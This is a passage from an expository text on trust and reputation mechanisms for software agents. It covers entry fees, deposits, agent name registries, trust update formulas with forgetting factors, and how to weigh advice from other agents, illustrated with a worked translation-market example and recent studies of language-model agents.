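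The simulations had 100 players and ran for 1,000 rounds. Each round, every player asked for one service and received one request. Providing a service took 1 point from the provider and gave the recipient 7, so the best possible average score was 6 a round. A third of the players always helped, a third never did, and a third decided by comparing how much the player asking had given with how much that player had taken. Players could switch to whatever strategy seemed to score best. Those who never helped changed their names after every transaction.

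Cooperation collapsed when the third group always helped strangers. Never helping strangers worked if everyone could see everyone's history, but failed if players knew only their own dealings, because honest players then got stuck in the starting deadlock. The adaptive policy did as well as never helping strangers when histories were shared, and much better when they were private.

The adaptive policy did slightly worse than the strict policy once about 10% of the population left after every round. Feldman and colleagues doubt that file-sharing networks would ever have such high turnover, since their other functions would break down first. A market where owners start an agent for one job and then shut it down could reach that level more easily.

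The policy also works better against some cheats than others. The simulated ones never gave anything, so *r* fell quickly. In the translation market, a truster following this policy would set its initial value to the success rate of recent strangers on their first jobs. With ten strangers, that estimate has a typical error of 0.13, far more than the drop from 0.784 to 0.735 that the truster needs to detect. Detecting a drop that small takes several hundred strangers. The policy also penalises honest newcomers for the conduct of unrelated strangers, and a hostile party could shut newcomers out by sending a stream of bad ones.

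### What a new name should cost

If changing names were expensive, a truster would not have to guess about strangers. Friedman and Resnick consider an entry fee for each name. If the system shares the proceeds among the players, no money is lost, but one fee cannot suit everyone. In their example, a tenth of the players leave each round, and rich players value money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Given the game's payoffs, the fee must be about 111 to deter rich players, but a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 before it leaves.

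In the translation market, suppose a translator charges 1 per job in advance. An honest job costs 0.75 to produce, leaving a profit of 0.25. A cheat sends back worthless text that costs nothing to produce, keeps the whole 1, and returns under a new name. Cheating once per name therefore stops being profitable when a name costs 1, the price of a job.

The same charge could instead be a deposit that the translator gets back when it leaves, unless it has failed. The table shows the average profit from one name under each arrangement, assuming that all customers drop a translator at its first failure and that there is always more work until then.

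| Translator | Fee of 1 | Deposit of 1, lost at first failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheat, one job | 0 | 0 |
| Poor but honest, works until first failure | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Good, works until first failure | +11.50 | +11.50 |
| Good, wants only three jobs | −0.26 | +0.68 |

The fee and the deposit both drive out cheats, as well as honest but poor translators, because they lose their customers after 3.3 jobs on average. The fee also keeps out a good translator that takes on only a little work, but the deposit doesn't, because it costs that translator almost nothing.

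A deposit can also compensate the truster. If the truster receives the forfeited deposit of 1, it loses 3 instead of 4 when a deal fails, and its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.75. It then gains 0.136 on average from dealing with a randomly chosen stranger, instead of losing 0.08, even if none of the poor translators leave.

The weakness of deposits is that someone has to judge whether a translator has failed, because a buyer that collects the deposit gains by complaining about good work. If the judge upholds only half of the justified complaints, the deposit has to be 2 to deter the same cheat. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because they don't require a judge.

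A fixed charge also fails against a cheat with many customers. A translator that takes ten jobs at once and delivers none keeps all ten payments, and a good reputation makes it easier to find ten customers. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this problem in *Tempting the Agent*. At each moment an agent either works honestly and protects its reputation, or takes a share of the business it currently holds and restarts from a worse position. A good reputation discourages cheating because it brings future income, but it also increases the amount the agent can take. The researchers consider a stake that grows with the agent's business. A larger stake makes cheating less attractive but raises the cost of honest work, and it can change how much effort an honest agent puts in. They also point out that an agent starting again has to win back its customers as well as pay for a new name.

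Another approach is to hold the payment in escrow until the work is done. Under ERC-8183, a standard that Ethereum developers proposed in February 2026, the client pays into a job account and an evaluator either releases the money or refunds it. If the evaluator is reliable, a cheat earns nothing and has no reason to come back, even if a new name is free. The truster still loses 3 on hiring a replacement and compensating its customer.

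### Tying agents to an owner

Friedman and Resnick's preferred remedy is a name that its holder cannot replace. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and grants one name per person in each arena, such as a single auction site. The applicant hides the name before submitting it, so the intermediary can sign it without reading it. Players may still use ordinary names, but others then treat them as cheats, so honest players choose the permanent kind. This restores nearly full cooperation without a fee. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed handing out such names at "pseudonym parties", where each person who attends gets one.

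One owner can run thousands of software agents, so the scarce name has to belong to the owner rather than the agent. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe an authority that checks whether the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates and enters the registration in a permanent public log. Reputation can build up on the domain, so a new software version doesn't erase it. They deliberately require only a domain, a version number, one working address and a certificate request. Naming the legal owner is optional, and they leave fees to a later document.

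The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS, and GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* is a working registry that uses it. GoDaddy executive Sine (2026) writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify who operates an agent. That claim goes further than the specification, whose minimum registration proves only control of the domain. GoDaddy sells domains, and Identity Digital (2026), which runs a large set of domain endings, in effect does too. In April, Identity Digital launched a rival identifier, DNSid, which it says binds every agent to a verifiable owner.

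The *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), a companion to ANS, sets rules for services that score agents. It rates how hard it is to escape a bad record under each kind of tie.

| Agent tied to | Way to escape | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain name | Register another, often for under $15 | Easy |
| Ethereum name | Buy another, which leaves a permanent record | Medium |
| Legal entity identifier | Form a new company | Medium |
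| Hash of a person's biometric data | Find another person | Hard |

A $15 domain deters a cheat only if the cheat expects to take less than $15 before customers notice. Each name may cost less than that, because a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains for free. A truster should therefore group agents by the domain their owner paid for.

Under the *Trust Index Open Specification*, a scoring service should check whether a new agent's owner has a bad record elsewhere and give any such record heavy weight. But agents in the lowest of its three identity grades need not name an owner, so a cheat can avoid the check by staying in that grade. The specification also forbids carrying reputation over from a revoked registration to a new one on the same domain. This stops a buyer from inheriting a domain's good record. Read literally, it would also let an owner erase an agent's bad record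 by revoking the agent and registering it again.

On other systems, a cheat can buy a good record. Under ERC-8004, an agent's ratings stay with it when its token passes to a new owner, so a buyer gets the ratings too. A truster that relies on them should check when the agent last changed owners.

These schemes disadvantage honest newcomers mainly by starting them near the bottom. An agent with the minimum registration gets a low score, and directories that use the scores list it lower, which is a form of dues. To raise the score, its owner can obtain a certificate that verifies the business, publish more about the agent or commission audits. The top grade requires a tie to a legal entity or to a person's biometric data, so an independent developer without a company would have to provide biometric data.

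Newcomers with money can raise their trust scores faster. A separate project on the Solana blockchain, also called ANS, sells names, and a sample record in its *Open Protocol Specification* lists one at 2.5 SOL, the blockchain's currency. An agent's collateral makes up 40% of its trust score, and 10 SOL earns the full 40 points out of 100. That is enough to lift a newcomer out of the lowest tier before its first job, while an equally good newcomer without the money has to earn those points from customers who can see that it is in the lowest tier.

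## Updating trust from one's own dealings

Once a truster has dealt with a peer, it can base its trust value on outcomes as well as on names, certificates and deposits. It needs a rule that computes a new trust value from the old one and the latest outcome, which Jonker and Treur called a *trust update function*.

The simplest is a weighted average:

new value = (1 − *w*) × old value + *w* × outcome.

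The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *w* sets how far a single outcome moves the trust value. With *w* at 0.2, a peer at 0.80 rises to 0.84 after a success and falls to 0.64 after a failure. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gives language-model agents this kind of rule for repeated negotiations. After each episode, the model reads the transcript, rates every other party from 0 to 1 and applies the fixed formula. Its instructions set the rating at 0.5 when an episode gave no clear evidence. Such an episode should leave the value unchanged, since the agent has learned nothing, but with *w* at 0.2 a peer at 0.90 would fall to 0.82 after one and to 0.76 after two.

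The beta formula has a similar form. If the truster has already had *n* dealings with the peer,

new value = old value + (outcome − old value) / (*n* + 3).

The first outcome moves the value a third of the way towards 1 or 0, the tenth moves it a twelfth of the way, and the hundredth only about 1% of the way. The truster therefore has to store the number of past dealings, *n*, along with the value. If a peer's trust value is 0.8, one more failure lowers it to 0.67 after three dealings, but only to 0.79 after 98.

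### Properties a designer can choose

Jonker and Treur listed properties that a designer may want an update function to have. One is *monotonicity*, which requires that if one peer has done at least as well as another in every dealing, its trust value is at least as high. Both rules above satisfy this, but a rule that lowered trust in a peer because its record was flawless would not.

The methods also differ in how long an outcome affects trust. A function with a window of ten uses only the last ten outcomes, so a failure counts fully for ten deals and then not at all. The beta formula uses every outcome. In the weighted average, each outcome loses a share *w* of its influence with every later deal.

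A designer can also fix how many good outcomes in a row make a peer trusted and how many bad ones undo that. Under the beta formula, the number of failures needed to lose trust grows with the number of past successes. After three successes from the uniform start, one failure takes a translator below the 0.8 threshold, but after fifty successes it takes twelve. Some functions can also make distrust permanent after a set number of failures, sometimes just one.

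Trust can rise and fall at the same speed, or rise slowly and fall fast. The table shows trust in a translator that succeeds five times and then fails once, under three rules that all start from the base rate of 0.784. The last row gives the exact value for a truster that knows the mix of good and poor peers in the market.

| Update rule | After five successes | After the failure | Successes needed to return to 0.8 |
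| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta formula | 0.94 | 0.82 | None |
| Balanced (*w* = 0.2) | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Slow to gain, fast to lose (*w* = 0.1 after a success, 0.5 after a failure) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 10 |
| Exact value | 0.90 | 0.74 | 4 |

The exact value falls much faster than it rises because a failure is much stronger evidence here than a success. A success multiplies the odds that the translator is good by 1.4, while a failure divides them by 15, so one failure cancels about eight successes. This is a reason for agents to lose trust quickly in a market where good peers hardly ever fail.

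The third rule lowers trust too much. Its value of 0.44 is below the reliability of every translator in the market. The value no longer estimates a probability, so the truster cannot sensibly compare it with the threshold. A translator that succeeded 90% of the time would average about 0.64 under this rule, and the truster would usually refuse it, although each deal with it is worth 0.50. A more cautious truster should raise its threshold instead of distorting the estimate.

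### What it costs to learn

An estimate based on a few dealings is very uncertain. The second column of the next table shows the range that contains the peer's true reliability with 95% probability, when 80% of its dealings so far have succeeded and the truster began with the flat curve. The other columns are for the translation market, where a truster that uses the exact value accepts a translator with no failures in 5 jobs, up to two in 20, or up to ten in 100.

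| Dealings | Range for a peer with an 80% record | Poor translators accepted | Good translators rejected | Average loss from testing a poor one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 17% | 10% | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 10.00 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | Almost none | Almost none | 50.00 |

Even after 100 dealings, a truster cannot tell whether a peer with an 80% record is slightly above or below the threshold. Judging peers is easier in the translation market because its two kinds of peer differ widely in reliability.

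A sensible truster would stop using a poor translator long before the 100th job. If it drops each translator at the first failure, a poor one lasts 3.3 jobs on average and costs it 1.67. The truster must then start again with another stranger, so the total cost depends on how many jobs it has to place. With three jobs, this policy breaks even. With five it earns 0.34, and with ten it earns 2.04, whereas a truster that knew a good translator from the start would earn 4.50 and 9.00. With 100 jobs, the ten-job trial described earlier earns about 70 of a possible 90. Learning therefore takes nearly all the profit when a truster has only a few jobs to place, and a much smaller share when it has many.

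Some designs account for a wide range of uncertainty by using its low end as the trust value. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how to settle contradictions between language-model agents that write to the same memory. An agent's trust is normally its share of correct entries in one subject, and it starts at 0.5. For high-stakes decisions, the system uses the *Wilson lower bound*, which for a perfect record of *n* dealings is about *n* / (*n* + 3.84). Five successes out of five give only 0.57, and a peer with a perfect record needs sixteen successes to reach 0.8, compared with three under the beta formula. This caution reduces the truster's profit on ordinary deals, but it makes sense where a mistake would do more damage than the payoffs include.

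### Forgetting old evidence

The beta formula assumes a fixed reliability, but an owner may replace the model behind an agent, or a busy service may start to cut corners. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a *forgetting factor* λ between 0 and 1. After each dealing the truster computes

*r* ← λ*r* + outcome, *s* ← λ*s* + (1 − outcome),

and puts the new *r* and *s* into the usual formula. An outcome that is *k* deals old then has a weight of λ^*k*. The truster needs only the two running totals, so it can throw the history away. With λ = 1 it forgets nothing, and with λ = 0 it remembers only the last deal.

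The weights add up to at most *N* = 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ), the effective number of remembered deals. This is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 50 for λ = 0.98. From the uniform start, the trust value of a peer that never fails rises towards a limit of (*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2). With λ below 2/3, that limit is under 0.8, so the translation buyer would reject even a perfect translator.

Suppose a translator succeeds 50 times in a row and then fails every time. The table shows how many failures the buyer suffers, at a loss of 4 each, before the trust value drops below 0.8. For the same setting, the last column gives the average number of deals before a chance failure or cluster of failures makes the buyer drop a good translator that has a long record and whose reliability never changes.

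| λ | Deals remembered | Highest possible value | Failures before the buyer stops | Deals before a steady good peer is dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All | Close to 1 | 12 | Practically never |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 7 | Practically never |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 4 | Practically never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.92 | 2 | About 380 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.86 | 1 | 50 |

Without forgetting (λ = 1), the buyer loses 48, nearly everything it earned from the first 50 jobs. Forgetting makes an even larger difference when the translator only declines to the level of a poor one. With average results, the buyer then needs about 94 deals to notice the decline with λ = 1, and about 15 with λ = 0.95.

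A factor of 0.95 seems to do little harm in this market because good translators are far above the threshold. A translator that succeeds 90% of the time is closer to it. With λ = 0.9, a buyer drops such a translator after two failures within eight deals, which happens after about 27 deals on average, although every deal with it is worth 0.50. A buyer that can pay for a reviewer should stop paying once the trust value passes 0.93, but with λ = 0.9 and the uniform start the value never gets above 0.92. The buyer would therefore pay for reviews of a good translator forever, at a cost of 0.14 a deal.

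Buchegger and Le Boudec (2004), in *A Robust Reputation System for P2P and Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, suggest choosing λ = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of dealings over which the peer's behaviour is expected to stay the same. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, object that nobody explains how to estimate *m*. They also show that a low λ can have a drastic effect. After five successes and then one failure, the ordinary formula gives 0.75, but with λ = 0.5 it gives just under 0.5, as if the truster knew almost nothing about the peer.

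ElSalamouny and colleagues then worked out the average error of the forgetting formula for peers that switch between hidden conditions, each with its own success rate. Their example had four conditions, with success rates of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Not forgetting at all was best for peers that almost never switched. It was also best for peers that switched at nearly every step, because their last few results did not help predict the next one and the long-run average predicted better. Forgetting helps with peers that switch but stay in each condition for a while.

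A truster can also discount past experience according to how much time has passed. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* halves the distance between an agent's trust and 0.5 every 30 days. A translator at 0.98 with no new jobs would fall below the buyer's threshold in about three weeks. That may be right for an agent whose owner updates it every month, but it needlessly discards evidence about one that has only been idle.

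### Building a record in order to cheat

Forgetting old experiences helps an agent handle a peer that changes for the worse, but not one that planned to cheat from the start, as the sellers of the fake painting on eBay did.

Suppose a translator does twenty jobs well, each a tenth of the usual size. Its trust value is then 21/22, or 0.95. It next accepts a job ten times the usual size, takes the payment and delivers nothing. The buyer gains 2 from the small jobs and loses 40 on the large one. With the prices used earlier, the translator makes a profit of 0.50 on the small jobs, so building the record costs it nothing.

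Weighting each outcome in proportion to the value of the deal, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest, only delays the problem. The twenty small jobs then count as two ordinary ones, and the trust value is 0.75. After ten more small jobs it reaches 0.8 and the buyer accepts. Keeping a separate record for large jobs avoids the problem.

The buyer can also limit its possible loss on each deal to what it has already earned from that translator, plus a small amount it is prepared to lose. If that amount is 0.40, the first job can be a tenth of the usual size, and each success lets the buyer make the next job 25% larger. After 21 successes it can offer a job ten times the usual size. Whenever the translator cheats, the buyer's net loss over the whole relationship is at most 0.40. The buyer doesn't need to estimate the translator's reliability, which is useful because a cheat's earlier good behaviour would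 make that estimate too high.

Instead of leaving after one large theft, a translator that knows the buyer's rule can keep cheating just often enough to stay above the threshold. Without forgetting, it can fail one job in five indefinitely, which reduces the buyer's average profit to zero. With λ = 0.9, recent failures weigh more, so the translator can fail only one evenly spaced job in twelve, and the buyer still earns 0.58 a deal. Buchegger and Le Boudec introduced fading partly to stop peers from building up a good name over time and then suddenly exploiting it. Fading cannot prevent the first theft, but it keeps a long good record from outweighing later ones.

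### What a truster cannot learn alone

A record is useful only if the truster meets the same peer again. A buyer that spread 100 jobs at random over 1,000 translators would use about 95 different ones, and nearly all its records would contain a single job. It can avoid this by returning to the translators that did well, but then it knows nothing about the other 900 or so.

An agent that learns only from its own dealings also gets no warning when a peer cheats others. If 1,000 buyers keep their results to themselves, a cheat can take one payment from each of them. This is Buchegger and Le Boudec's main objection to relying only on one's own observations, which are otherwise attractive because nobody can falsify them.

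Bad luck early on can also exclude a good peer permanently. A buyer that uses the exact value drops a translator whose first failure comes before its ninth success, which happens to about 17% of good translators. This is the right decision while strangers are plentiful, since a new one is then the better choice, but it hurts the buyer when there are only a few translators to choose from. The buyer soon finds out if it has overrated a translator, but it stops using one it has underrated and so gets no chance to correct the error, as with a mistaken stereotype.

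Fading can bring such peers back. If the truster keeps multiplying *r* and *s* by λ while a peer is idle, the trust value drifts towards the initial value. A translator that failed its only job starts at 0.52 under the base-rate formula and reaches 0.63 when the weight of that failure has halved, which is enough for a supervised job. Buchegger and Le Boudec also fade the record of an idle peer so that it can regain trust, but they multiply the imaginary starting dealings as well. Successes and failures then shrink in the same proportion, so the trust value stays the same until new evidence arrives. However, if trust drifts back to the initial value, a cheat can wait instead of taking a new name. A truster that needs more evidence than its own dealings provide has to ask others. In TRAVOS, a model from 2006, it does so only when its own evidence is too weak.

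### How language-model agents use their own history

A language model can be given a list of a peer's past answers and make no use of it. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simulated peers, one always right and one always wrong. The researchers gave two small models five past rounds, a new question and both peers' answers to it, and trained them by rewarding correct final answers. They then swapped the peers' roles on the last question only, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer.

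A model that relied on its peers' past records should have followed the trusted peer and failed. But when the peers showed their reasoning, the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. Its choices depended mainly on the content of the answers and little on which peer had given them. This did little harm as long as one peer was right. When both were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% on mathematics and 32.4% on programming, although the same model trained without peers scored about 64% on both.

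Zhou and colleagues' remedy splits the work into two stages. In the first, the model receives only the past rounds and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it receives the summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the past rounds. During training, one version also gets a reward for naming the most reliable peer in the first stage. When the researchers gave the same reward to a model that received everything at once, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

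They then used four peers running on the same model. One always argued for the right answer, and the other three slipped in small errors. On 90 general-knowledge questions, with only the final answers visible, a small model scored 70.0% without access to the history and 85.6% with the two-stage method. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 84.4% to 96.7%. The gains were less regular on 40 hard science questions, where one question is worth 2.5 points. The past rounds did not include the correct answers, so the model had to mark its peers' old work itself. The small model picked out the reliable peer 97% of the time on general knowledge but only about half the time on science, compared with 25% for guessing.

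These peers were also unusually easy to judge because each was always right or always wrong. Even two past rounds were enough to raise the small model's score. A poor translator in the running example is harder to judge, because it completes two jobs without a failure 49% of the time.

The method makes an agent vulnerable to a peer that builds up a good record and then fails. When the trusted peer gave a wrong answer and another gave the right one, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7%, below the 84.4% it scored without any history. On those figures, using the record helps only if the trusted peer is wrong less than about a quarter of the time. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, lost only 4.5 points in the same test, but it had gained only 1.2 points from the history. Zhou and colleagues suggest having the model also work out its own answer before it looks at the others. This helped most models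 when every peer was wrong, though they still did worse than usual.

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, keep the record outside the model's text, as numbers that the system updates after every task. It first represents each task as a direction in space, so that similar tasks point in similar directions. For a new task, a peer's score is in effect

score = sum over past tasks of (±1) × γ^age × similarity²,

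with +1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The factor γ is a forgetting factor, and the similarity is between the old task and the new one. A peer can therefore have a high score for mathematics and a low one for programming without anyone having to define the categories. The design also limits how far any single result can change the memory, which protects it against noise but would make it slow to react to one very serious failure. The score is a difference between successes and failures, so a truster could not compare it directly with a decision threshold. A second table records which peers tend to be right or wrong together.

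Feng and colleagues tested the memory on 2,685 tasks in mathematics, question answering and programming. Three small models served as peers, each strongest in one of the fields, and a central model chose whose answer to use. The researchers also made three altered versions of the test by giving the strongest peer's correct answer to a weaker peer in 50%, 70% or 90% of the tasks where this was possible. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest of the five central models they tried.

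| Share of answers swapped | Qwen3-0.6B alone | With Σ-Mem | Qwen3.5-9B alone | With Σ-Mem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.5% | 71.8% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 56.4% | 68.9% | 66.0% |
| 70% | 50.5% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 46.2% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 77.0% |

At 50%, four of the five central models did worse with the memory than without it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the data, because half of the history pointed to one peer and half to another. That explains why the memory could not help, but not why it made results worse. A truster with contradictory evidence should give it little weight and judge the current answer instead, which the system had no reliable way to do.

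They also ran the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a single record per peer for all subjects. It scored 51.4% on the unaltered test, at least 12 points below every model with Σ-Mem, which suggests how much a truster loses by combining different kinds of task in one trust value. Across the four versions of the test, it scored 0.6 to 4.7 points lower than always using the best single peer. Much of that gap is probably due to the formula's memory being only ten deals long, since the peers' reliability was steady within each version.

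Both the beta formula and Σ-Mem depend on someone telling the system afterwards which answers were right. In a further test, Feng and colleagues varied the share of tasks for which they revealed this from 5% to 100%, and accuracy rose steadily with the share. In open-ended work, an agent may rarely learn whether a peer's answer was right, and its record will then grow much more slowly than the number of its dealings.

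## Asking trusted peers for advice

Asking other agents about a peer takes time and sometimes money, and the answers may be mistaken or dishonest. The truster therefore has to decide when to ask, which agents to ask and how many, and how much to believe their answers.

### When advice is worth having

In Yu and Singh's model, a truster asks others about a peer only if it has never dealt with that peer itself. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), the decision depends on how much evidence the truster has. The model uses the beta formula with the uniform start and adds a measure of *confidence*, which is the share of the area under the beta curve that lies within a margin ε of the trust value. The truster asks for advice if its confidence is below a minimum it has set. The table uses a margin of 0.1.

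| Record | Trust value | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dealings | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 successes | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 10 successes, 10 failures | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 79 successes, 19 failures | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With a minimum of 0.95, the translation buyer would ask about every peer except the last. Asking about the peer with ten failures is a waste, because its reliability is almost certainly below the 0.8 threshold. The rule is based on how uncertain the estimate is and doesn't account for whether an answer could change the decision.

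*Sequential Decision Making with Untrustworthy Service Providers* (Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2008) presents a method in which learning a supplier's true quality has value only if it would change the truster's choice. This happens when another supplier turns out to be better than the current favourite, or when the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The truster averages the possible gains and adds the result to the supplier's expected payoff before choosing. In a simulated market where agents appraise paintings and buy opinions from competitors, an agent using this method easily beat all the finalists of two earlier competitions.

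The translation buyer would refuse a stranger without advice, so advice helps only when it turns a refusal into a profitable deal. An honest adviser with three past dealings will recommend the stranger if all three succeeded. For a single job, its advice is worth

0.3 × 0.98³ × 0.90 − 0.7 × 0.70³ × 0.50 = 0.13.

A report from an adviser with one past dealing is worth only 0.02 to the buyer, and a report from one with ten is worth 0.21, out of a possible 0.27. The buyer should pay no more than the report is worth, unless it expects to give the stranger more work later.

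### Choosing advisers

A reliable translator may be a poor judge of other translators, or may recommend its friends. *Using Recommendations for Managing Trust in Distributed Systems* (Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, 1997) therefore keeps two values for each agent. *Direct trust* is trust in the agent itself for some task, and *recommender trust* is trust in what it says about others. Both run from −1 for complete distrust to 4, with 0 for ignorance. An adviser's recommender value reflects how closely its judgements match the truster's own.

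In their example, Alice wants to know whether Eric is a good car mechanic. She asks Bob, who has no experience of Eric and forwards the question to Cathy, who rates Eric at 3. The answer returns through Bob and lists the advisers it passed through so that Alice can take them into account. Each rating has an expiry date. If Cathy changes her mind, she sends the new rating to everyone who asked her, and they pass it on.

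Alice multiplies the rating by each adviser's recommender trust, divided by 4. If she trusts Bob at 2 and Cathy at 3, she gets

2/4 × 3/4 × 3 = 1.125.

Another adviser, David, gives her a result of 2.5 for Eric. She keeps the lower figure, 1.125, which makes Eric look barely trustworthy. Keeping the lower figure is a bad way to combine reports, because an additional adviser can only lower the result, and a favourable report from someone Alice hardly trusts will lower it the most. Alice also needs a value for Cathy, whom she may know only through Bob. Abdul-Rahman and Hailes admit that the formula rests largely on intuition.

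Yu and Singh developed this kind of *referral chain* further. A truster asks its neighbours about a peer, and each neighbour either reports its own experience or names other agents to ask. The truster contacts those agents itself, ignores any it has already visited, and gives up on a chain after six steps. In the simulations, each agent had four neighbours and remembered up to twelve acquaintances, from which it occasionally chose new neighbours. Six steps with four neighbours could in principle reach 5,460 agents, far more than the 500 in the largest simulation, so the limit does little to reduce the work of searching.

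Agents in this model report only their own direct experience, because otherwise a rumour could return to its source and be mistaken for new evidence. The truster combines the reports using a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory that multiplies the weights, removes contradictions and rescales the result. If one adviser puts 0.8 on "trustworthy" and another 0.9, with the rest on "either", the combined weight on "trustworthy" is 0.98.

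The rule works badly when advisers disagree. An adviser whose only response was good puts all its weight on "trustworthy". If another adviser has had nine bad responses and one middling one, it puts 0.9 on "untrustworthy" and 0.1 on "either". The combined weight on "trustworthy" is then 1, so one good response has cancelled nine bad ones. Yu and Singh also give a report from six steps away the same weight as one from a neighbour, and they rely on there being enough honest agents to outweigh malicious ones.

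Word of mouth caught agents that changed for the worse. One agent in their simulations built up a good reputation and then answered only a quarter of the requests it should have answered. Its reputation fell until no other agent kept it as a neighbour. Word of its behaviour spread faster among 20 agents than among 100. In the larger group, the others eventually forgot the offender, and its reputation returned to zero, the same as a newcomer's.

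### How many advisers to ask

Sen and Sajja (2002), in *Robustness of Reputation-based Trust*, calculated how many advisers a truster needs when some of them lie. Each adviser says whether a supplier is good or bad, liars always say the opposite of what they believe, and the truster follows the majority. If *l* of *N* agents lie and the truster picks *q* at random, the probability that most of them are honest is

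sum over all *i* > *q*/2 of C(*N* − *l*, *i*) × C(*l*, *q* − *i*) / C(*N*, *q*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from *n*. The truster asks the smallest number that makes this probability high enough. With 12 liars among 40 agents, it needs eleven advisers for a 95% guarantee. In a very large population where 30% lie independently, a single adviser misleads the truster 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, a majority of nine 10% and a majority of fifteen 5%.

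The method needs no record of individual advisers, so a new agent can use it at once, but it does need an estimate of how many agents lie. In simulations with 40 users, performance held steady until about 16 users lied, then declined. Sen and Sajja attribute the decline to the truster having to ask more agents than exist. By their formula, however, 33 advisers always include an honest majority when 16 of 40 lie. Honest users saw suppliers' results imperfectly, so their mistakes may explain part of the decline. Performance also suffered when trusters underestimated the number of liars.

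Honest advisers can be wrong in the translation market too. A poor translator succeeds 70% of the time, so an adviser that has dealt with it once has probably seen a success. If nine honest advisers each judge it by a single dealing, the majority endorses it 90% of the time. If they report their counts instead, the buyer sees nine outcomes and accepts the translator only if all nine are successes, which happens 4% of the time. A truster should therefore ask advisers for numbers of successes and failures instead of verdicts.

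More advisers don't help if they all rely on one source. If nine advisers repeat what one agent told them, and that agent is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is also wrong 30% of the time. With nine independent advisers who each had that error rate, the majority would be wrong only 10% of the time. Pooling counts can mislead even more, because nine copies of one report of ten successes look like 90 successes and raise the trust value from 0.92 to 0.99. The truster can ask for each job's identifier and count each job only once. This would not help if the advisers run on the same language model and make the same mistakes when they judge a translation.

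### Combining and discounting reports

TRAVOS adds the successes and failures that advisers report to the truster's own, then applies the beta formula to the totals. Suppose the buyer has had three successes with a translator. One adviser reports eight successes, a second reports ten, and a third reports five successes and one failure. The totals of 26 successes and one failure give a trust value of 27/29 = 0.93, and confidence rises from 0.42 to 0.96.

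The buyer would have reached the same result by seeing all 27 outcomes itself, provided that the translator treats every customer alike and the advisers report accurately and truthfully. If the translator works harder for a large customer, for example, that customer's honest report will be too favourable for a small one. Teacy and colleagues add that everyone must mean the same thing by a success and that the reports must be independent.

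A liar can gain influence by claiming more experience. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an agent's combined record gives a trust value of 0.66. Adding a report of about 200 successes and 200 failures lowers it to 0.61, while adding a report of about 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51.

Subjective logic reduces the weight of a doubtful report by turning part of it into uncertainty. The truster multiplies the report's belief and disbelief by its trust in the adviser and increases the uncertainty by the amount removed. Suppose an adviser tells a buyer about ten successes and no failures. The belief is 10/12 = 0.83 and the uncertainty is 0.17, so at a base rate of 0.5 the trust value is 0.92. If the buyer trusts the adviser at 0.8, the belief falls to 0.67, the uncertainty rises to 0.33 and the trust value is 0.83. If the buyer trusts the adviser at 0.6, belief and uncertainty are both 0.50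 and the trust value is 0.75, which is below the threshold.

The choice of base rate matters as much as the adviser's reliability. The table compares the two starting values used earlier with the exact answer. It assumes an adviser that tells the truth with the stated probability and otherwise gives every translator the same praise.

| Trust in the adviser | Start of 0.5 | Base rate of 0.784 | Exact value |
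| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

With the uniform start, the buyer rejects translators that it should accept when an adviser trusted at 0.6 recommends them. The base rate puts a stranger just below the threshold, so the buyer accepts a translator even on the recommendation of an adviser that it hardly believes.

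Discounting also limits the useful length of a referral chain. If Alice trusts Bob's referrals at 0.8 and Bob trusts Cathy's reports at 0.8, Alice should trust Cathy's reports at 0.64. With the uniform start, the ten successes Cathy reports then give the translator a trust value of 0.77, so one extra link takes it below the threshold.

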